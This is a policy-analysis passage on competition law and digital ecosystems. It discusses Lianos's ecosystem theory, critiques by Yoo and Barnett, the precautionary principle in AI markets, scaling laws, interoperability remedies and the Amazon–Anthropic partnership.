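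The phone and watch discussed earlier fit this model, with the phone as the core product. A booking platform fits it less well, because a hotel room is not an accessory to anything else on the site. Lianos and colleagues consider the notice too narrow because it does not capture the complexity of systems other than aftermarkets.

Looking at the whole system can make harm to competition harder to prove, as an American case shows. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court considered contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards. It held that card services for shops and for cardholders formed a single market, because each group's demand depends on the other's. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove net harm across both groups. If a card network charges shops $1 more per purchase and gives cardholders $1 more in rewards, a court that looks only at shops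 sees a price rise, but it may see no net change once it counts cardholders too.

So the feedback that Lianos and his co-authors want authorities to notice made the case harder to prove. Justice Breyer dissented, comparing the two services to petrol and tyres, which drivers use together but nobody would put in one market. Lianos also points to later rulings that are more favourable to plaintiffs. In the case about Google's advertising exchange, the court held that products serving one side of an industry belong in their own market if specialist firms can sustainably sell them. In *Epic Games v. Google* (2025), a federal appeals court focused on how Google treated different brands within the Android ecosystem.

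The Android judgment, the notice and American Express all still use relevant markets, so Lianos's view that an authority can do without market definition goes well beyond them. Google's defence and the American Express ruling show that a company can use a system-wide view to justify its conduct. An authority that adopted Lianos's approach would need to decide in advance when benefits to one group could excuse harm to another.

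### Is the concept new, and does it punish success?

Yoo argues that the word "ecosystem" in the Commission's notice adds something only where it reaches beyond aftermarkets and bundles, and that for those cases the notice lists factors but gives no guidance on how to weigh them. Network effects, for instance, may matter little when customers use several services. *Do Ecosystems Exist in EU Competition Law?*, a paper listed by the International Center for Law & Economics, accepts that the term captures the expansion of digital conglomerates but questions whether there is a distinctive legal theory behind it.

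The best answer in Lianos's own work concerns dependence. Lianos and colleagues identify a "black spot" in the law where an orchestrator has power over its complementors but not over a whole market. The rules on aftermarkets and bundles do not cover, for example, a hotel that depends on a platform with a modest market share.

But other rules sometimes do. Sources at the Greek authority told Business Daily that 15 EU countries had provisions protecting complementors that depend financially on platforms, and Lianos and colleagues cite a 2022 French decision that used the concept of economic dependence against Google. For a single hotel in a country with such a law, Article 2A might add very little. It would add more where hundreds of hotels depended on one platform, because the authority could examine the whole network instead of each relationship separately. In *Ecosystems and Competition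 Law* (2024), Lianos describes the theory as "still in the making".

Yoo's other main objection is that the test could punish success. Yoo takes the criteria from Jacobides and Lianos, who look for a central position in an ecosystem of paramount importance. A company can reach that position by excluding rivals or by making a better product, and a regulator cannot tell which from the company's importance alone. If the law penalised importance, companies would have less reason to innovate. Suppose a project costs €40 million and has a one-in-two chance of earning €100 million, for an expected profit of €10 million. If success always brought a €30 million penalty, the company would expect to lose €5 million and would not invest.

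Article 2A would not have worked like that, because it required proof of abuse as well as importance. A successful company that committed no abuse would not have been liable. Ordinary dominance law also requires abuse. A firm may become dominant by being better than its rivals, and it breaks the law only if it abuses its position.

The abuse requirement only partly solves the problem, because authorities make mistakes. If a successful company has a 10% chance of being wrongly penalised, the expected profit in the example falls to €8.5 million, so the company still invests. Expected profit reaches zero only when that chance is two in three. Actual companies also face legal costs and years of uncertainty, which the example leaves out. How much Article 2A would have discouraged innovation therefore depends on how clearly Greece defined abuse, and the draft was weak on this point. Lianos and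 colleagues recall that the Commission once relied on unequal bargaining power in several cases but stopped, apparently because others thought it allowed intervention that was too broad and open to political influence.

Yoo offers Android as an example of earned success. Anyone can build on its open code, as Amazon did with Fire OS, while Samsung gave up competing with Android through its own system and Huawei took more than a decade to launch one. Yoo infers that Google may have won by investing and solving difficult technical problems. But the Commission found in the Android case that Google's contracts had stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices, which makes Fire OS a weak example. Google could have built the better system and still have excluded a rival, so an authority has to examine conduct separately from success.

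Yoo also objects that when a regulator's remedy gives complementors access to an existing platform, they have less reason to support a new one. Dissatisfied hotels, for example, might finance a rival booking site if they could not get better terms from the old one. Lianos's slides from February 2026, eight months after Yoo's article, contain no reply to this or to Yoo's other points. Lianos had earlier told The Counterbalance that Article 2A would not really develop new remedies, but this only partly answers the objection, because existing remedies can already include access.

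### Public rules and private governance

Lianos never expected competition law to be enough on its own. In *Mind The (Institutional) Gap*, Lianos (2022) argued that competition law had concentrated on rivalry between platforms and left the struggles inside them to contract law, transparency rules and voluntary codes. He does not regard this as neutral, because where the law sets no rules, the orchestrator uses its own to decide how the members divide what they create.

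Contract law is a weak check on those rules. Lianos and colleagues point out that it examines contracts one at a time, although an ecosystem's members depend on many connected agreements, as Michelin discovered with its PAX tyre. Its fairness tests mostly concern whether someone consented properly, and it does not aim to redistribute gains for its own sake. A ranking algorithm can also penalise a hotel without relying on any clause that a judge could strike out. The writer Shoshana Zuboff calls such arrangements "uncontracts", because they replace promises and negotiation with automatic procedures.

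Authorities can use competition law against some of this conduct, but usually only after it has happened and once they have established that the firm is dominant. Regulation can apply earlier. The Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on designated gatekeepers, so the Commission does not have to assess each firm's position in a market. Gatekeepers must show that they comply, and they cannot defend a prohibited practice by pointing to its benefits, apart from narrow exceptions for matters such as security. The EU's Data Act covers many companies that are not gatekeepers. It gives people access to data they generate, makes it easier to switch between data-processing services and protects smaller firms from contracts that unfairly restrict access to data.

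Fixed duties are quicker to apply than Article 2A would have been, but less sensitive to differences between ecosystems. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 is more flexible because the regulator writes requirements for each designated company. A company may also defend a breach if the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition and effective competition remains.

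Lianos and colleagues would combine such rules with better private governance. They set out nine options, from an orchestrator that gives its members a say to publicly owned digital infrastructure. Options in between include a council representing everyone the ecosystem affects, an independent body for disputes, and a code of conduct overseen by an ombudsman. They borrow their method from the legal scholar Neil Komesar, who argued for comparing imperfect institutions with each other. A market's failure does not prove that a regulator would do better, or the reverse. Lianos and colleagues call non-intervention problematic and leave it out of the nine, but they would have to include it in the comparison to persuade Yoo.

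They also warn that a company may adopt the required procedures on paper and carry on as before. For example, an orchestrator could appoint an ombudsman and then ignore the ombudsman's findings. They propose continuous monitoring and rules that regulators can adjust as they learn. A small authority may not have the staff and technical knowledge this requires.

A transparency rule could reveal why the hotel was demoted in the ranking, an ombudsman could hear its complaint, and the competition authority could step in if the practice was weakening competition across the sector. Lianos and colleagues do not prescribe any particular combination, because they think the choice depends on the problem, the society's values and how capable its institutions are. A government that wanted to revive Article 2A would still have to decide which disputes should go to the ombudsman and which justified a competition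 case.

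## Applying the framework to chips, cloud, data and foundation models

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to make and sell AI: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Several companies work in more than one layer. Amazon, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, sells its own models and owns part of Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models. An authority that studied each layer separately could miss how these positions support one another, so Lianos's approach seems well suited to AI.

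However, his 2025 article on AI, *Synthetic futures and competition law*, makes little use of the framework. Lianos mostly collects concerns that competition authorities had already raised, and he remarks that the authorities did little to adapt their conventional models of exclusion to AI. He discusses ecosystem theories of harm in one short passage. According to the authorities' reports he cites, AI could lock customers further into an ecosystem they already use, and a firm that controls a phone platform, search engine or office software could steer its users towards its own AI products.

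### The concerns, layer by layer

Authorities worry about dominance and foreclosure in chips because Nvidia makes so many of those that AI developers need. Larger models trained on more data tend to perform better, so developers need a lot of computing power, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, points out that Nvidia faces competition from AMD and from chips that Google and Amazon design. These chips give some developers an alternative, though a firm can be dominant without being the only supplier.

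Most developers rent their computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or a specialist such as CoreWeave. Complicated tariffs, weak interoperability and egress fees (charges for moving data out) can make it hard for customers to leave. Suppose a hospital stores 1,000 terabytes with a provider that charges an egress fee of $50 per terabyte. Leaving would cost $50,000, which the hospital would take two and a half years to recover if a competitor saved it $20,000 a year. Even if the fee were abolished, the hospital might still have to rewrite software that relies on the first provider's tools.

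Early models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion relied on public data, but the UK competition authority warned that developers could run out of it. Companies with their own data, or enough money to license other people's, would then have an advantage. Lianos adds that models can deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on AI output, so synthetic data may not be a cheap replacement. But a newcomer can reduce its need for data by building on an open model. Barnett reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with parts of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

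Users are another source of data. Their questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. Lianos thinks this loop could exclude competitors more effectively than earlier data loops did. But he also notes that a model's performance is largely fixed once training ends, so an extra user doesn't benefit the others until the developer retrains it. That makes the loop slower than the network effects on a booking site, where every new hotel is immediately useful to travellers.

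The last concern is partnerships between cloud firms and model developers, which the FTC (2025) examined in a staff report. A cloud firm might deny competitors access to its partner's model, favour its own applications or tie the model to products that customers already use. Lianos cites an OECD report, according to which such partnerships may be harmless now and still do serious damage later.

### The case for acting early

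The authorities admit in their reports that nobody can accurately predict how new foundation models will affect competition. Lianos thinks authorities should sometimes act anyway, under the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before anyone has established how likely it is.

His argument depends on what an authority knows. Under risk, the authority knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, it has no basis for assigning probabilities, and under ignorance it does not even know all the outcomes. Suppose a partnership could cause €100 million of harm and a restriction would cost €5 million. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 5%. An authority could estimate that chance from a long record of similar partnerships, but with AI it may be unable to tell whether the chance is 1% or 20%, and therefore whether the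 restriction is worthwhile.

Lianos favours precaution here because some harm is irreversible or very difficult to reverse. Feedback in a complex system can also turn a small event into a large one, so an analysis based on typical outcomes may underestimate the worst cases. To limit intervention, he adopts the philosopher Daniel Steel's requirement that a measure be proportionate to the plausibility and severity of the threat. He also wants authorities to proceed in steps and revise their remedies as they learn. For example, an authority might first require a cloud firm to report its AI investments, and restrict them only if it found exclusive terms in the reports.

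Lianos would allow even a ban when an authority has no advance evidence about possible harmful outcomes and containing them would be impossible or very costly. This fits badly with proportionality, because an authority that cannot describe the harm cannot judge how plausible or severe it is. His approach to intermediate cases is easier to defend. Authorities would sort conduct into categories by how likely it was to cause serious harm and make firms in the riskier categories prove that their conduct was safe.

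Lianos answers the common objection that precaution deters innovation by arguing that an authority can take precautions to protect innovation, keeping several future paths open. If one company's chips and software became the only practical way to train a model, researchers with different designs might never get to try them. He thinks the direction of innovation matters as well as the amount.

This is a good reply when a firm is closing off alternatives, but a restriction can also close them off. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might never have launched ChatGPT. Lianos accepts that authorities should count the benefits lost by intervening as a possible harm. They would then be comparing two uncertain losses, and the precautionary principle gives them no reason to fear one more than the other.

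### Barnett's "precrime" critique

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares early intervention in AI to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He mainly disputes claims about leveraging, restating an argument associated with the Chicago school of antitrust that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service and competing developers supply the model at its cost of $20. A cloud monopolist can then charge $80 for the computing power. If it makes customers buy its own model for $30, they will pay only $70 for the computing power. After the $20 cost of the model, the monopolist still earns $80.

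Barnett accepts an important exception, which is that tying can protect a monopoly by forcing a challenger to enter two markets at once. The US government made a similar argument against Microsoft, which had built a browser into Windows and restricted how its competitor Netscape could reach users.

He doubts that AI partnerships work like this, because most are not exclusive. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was at first its only cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, and in October Microsoft gave that up too. OpenAI has made deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, while Microsoft has invested in competing developers such as Mistral. Owning a search engine or office software also does not seem to be enough to win in AI. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the American chatbot market, against 9.4% for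 Microsoft's Copilot and almost 6% for Google's Gemini, though these figures are a year old.

The contracts show that Microsoft did not lock OpenAI in. They are weaker evidence that authorities should have left the partnership alone, because the terms loosened after American, British and European regulators had begun examining it. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, as that scrutiny grew. Nobody knows whether Microsoft would have made the same concessions without the scrutiny.

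Barnett also argues that anyone who wants to block a partnership should be able to name another source of billions of dollars for a developer that is losing money. That argument was strong when OpenAI was small, but it is weaker now for the largest developers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put the proceeds of Anthropic's share offering at $81.3 billion. A newcomer without Anthropic's customers could not expect to raise money that way.

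One of Barnett's examples of overreach fits Lianos's argument fairly well. In its search case against Google, the US Justice Department first wanted Google to sell its investments in AI developers, then asked only for notice of such investments. Barnett objects to both demands. But a duty to give notice imposes little burden and a court can easily end it, so it is close to the proportionate, revisable step that Lianos recommends.

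### Do scaling laws reveal an ecosystem?

The ecosystem idea has a larger role in *‘Scaling Laws’ and Interoperability as the Backbone of the Digital Economy*, a December 2025 working paper by Economides, Lianos and Makridis. They describe digital ecosystems as lattices of complementarities that link users, developers, data and infrastructure. In mathematics, a lattice is an ordered set in which any two options have a smallest option that includes both and a largest option that both include. For owning only a phone and owning only a watch, these are owning both and owning neither, the two options on the left side of the supermodularity condition. A lattice lets economists apply the same condition to a large system.

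The paper calls scaling laws "empirical signatures of supermodular relationships". A scaling law is a regular pattern relating an AI model's error to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. If such patterns did reveal supermodularity, authorities could use them to measure what holds an ecosystem together.

The authors have more than AI in mind, including operating systems and payments. The connection is fairly direct in a payment network, where each new shop makes the card more useful to everyone who holds one. In AI it is less direct. One widely used scaling law has this form:

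error = fixed minimum + size term + data term

The size term shrinks as the model grows, and the data term shrinks as the developer adds data. Suppose the minimum is 1.0, a larger model reduces the size term from 0.6 to 0.4, and more data reduces the data term from 0.5 to 0.3. The error is the sum of the three, so it starts at 2.1. Either change alone reduces it to 1.9, and both together reduce it to 1.7. The extra data cuts the error by 0.2 whatever the model's size, so on this measure size and data are not complements.

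They may still be complements in value. If a hospital can use the model only when its error is below 1.8, neither change has value without the other. But that complementarity comes from the hospital's needs, which the scaling law does not describe. The paper's claim of superlinear returns, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the result, also needs evidence from outside the scaling law. Each extra dollar spent on training usually reduces error by less than the one before. Revenue could still grow faster than spending if the slightly better model won most of the customers, but an authority would have to show that with sales data.

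A scaling law for a single model can show that its developer gains from being large, but that is an ordinary economy of scale. An ecosystem needs a specific link between independent firms. A developer needs chips, but if any good chips will do, the link is generic, like the one between tea and boiling water. Comparing the same model on different companies' chips and clouds would give better evidence of a specific link. Jacobides and colleagues say a platform's supermodular complementarities can arise in either consumption or production. An authority would have to say which it meant, because it would look for the first in customers' choices and the second in engineering costs.

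### Interoperability as a remedy

Economides and colleagues treat interoperability as a way to weaken the links that entrench power while keeping those that support quality, safety and innovation. In *Interoperability in the presence of network effects*, Economides (2024) distinguishes horizontal from vertical interoperability. Horizontal interoperability is between products at the same level of the value chain, such as two clouds that exchange data. Vertical interoperability is between products at different levels, such as office software and the models it accepts from any developer.

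The authors acknowledge that such duties can weaken useful complementarities, create security and privacy risks and sometimes reduce the incentive to invest. Suppose a company's office software is worth 20 to a customer who uses it with the company's own model and 16 to one who uses it with a competing model. A duty to open the software raises the value with a competing model to 19, but extra security checks lower the value with the company's own model to 19.5. If 80% of customers use the company's own model, the average customer gains 0.2. If 90% do, the average customer loses 0.15, unless prices fall or enough people switch. The duty's initial effect therefore looks worst where the company is most entrenched, which is also where the authors have the most reason to want the duty.

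The scope of interoperability also matters. In a theoretical model, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A network approach to interoperability*, find that full interoperability across an industry maximises total welfare, while interoperability within a coalition of platforms does not. The EU may soon face this question in cloud computing. Stan (2026), in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, reported in June that the European Commission was about to find provisionally that AWS and Azure met the threshold in the Digital Markets Act. Requiring them to connect with every other cloud would be closer to industry-wide interoperability than requiring them to connect mainly with each other, which would be closer to a coalition.

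The choice between horizontal and vertical duties also remains open. NET Institute's *Interoperability as a Design Principle in the Digital Economy* (2026), the programme for a March workshop on the paper, listed as a discussion question whether the two differ in their structural effects.

### An application: Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic covers most of the stack. Barnett describes a March 2024 deal in which Amazon invested $4 billion and Anthropic agreed to use AWS as its main cloud provider and Amazon's AI chips for future models. Amazon also added Claude to Bedrock, its service for companies that build AI applications. By November 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and held 14.6% of Anthropic. Lianos's article does not analyse this relationship, so the conclusions here are this report's own application of his framework.

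On Bedrock, Amazon is the orchestrator because it decides which models to offer and on what terms. Anthropic, the other model developers on Bedrock and the companies that build applications there are complementors. Anthropic also sets the terms for businesses that build on Claude, which makes it the orchestrator of a smaller ecosystem. It counts as independent under the definition because, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and Amazon's shares carry none.

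The glue is the extra value of having Claude and Amazon's cloud together. A bank that keeps its records with Amazon can use Claude through its existing account. But Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their clouds, with much the same convenience, so this part of the link is fairly generic. Any saving from designing Claude and Amazon's chips to suit each other would be more specific. To measure it, an authority would need to compare the cost and speed of running Claude on each company's chips.

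Lock-in could come from Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose a competitor offers to do a $10 million computing job for $8 million. If Anthropic has not yet reached its minimum spending, moving the job costs an extra $8 million because it still owes Amazon the $10 million. Above the minimum, it can take the cheaper offer. An authority assessing lock-in would therefore need the contract and a forecast of how much capacity Anthropic will use.

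Anthropic has other large suppliers besides Amazon. Its commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, while its commitment to Google, which totals about $121.3 billion and ends in July 2033, averages about $16.5 billion a year. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also lists Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers, but warns that contracted capacity may not be powered and online when Anthropic needs it. In a shortage, even a company with four suppliers could struggle to replace one.

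Anthropic also relies on cloud providers to reach customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. This increase shows growing reliance on three companies together, not on Amazon alone. A competition authority would have to find out how many Bedrock customers would buy Claude directly or through Google if Amazon stopped selling it.

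The most obvious possible harm is that Amazon could favour its own Nova models by giving Anthropic less computing power or making Claude harder to find on Bedrock. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first. Amazon's stake in Anthropic discourages this, because if Anthropic's profit fell by $100 million, Amazon would lose about $14.6 million through its stake, as well as fees and rent. But the stake also gives Amazon a reason to compete less hard against Claude with Nova, or to give worse treatment to developers in which it has no shares. To test these possibilities, an authority would need Nova's pricing and investment plans, and records of how Bedrock ranks and supplies different models.

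Amazon may also have what Lianos calls panopticon power. The prospectus says the marketplace arrangements give cloud providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Amazon could exploit this information, but proving harm would require further evidence, such as internal documents showing that the Nova team used it to undercut Anthropic or copy its plans.

The strongest evidence against entrenchment comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of them trail the best closed models by only months, so Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it little power to stop other companies from getting good models. But open models still have to run on chips in a data centre. If models become nearly interchangeable, competition will push down their prices, and cloud firms may keep more of the value. An authority could test this by checking whether businesses that replace Claude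 with an open model also move to a cheaper cloud, or stay with Amazon because their data is already there.
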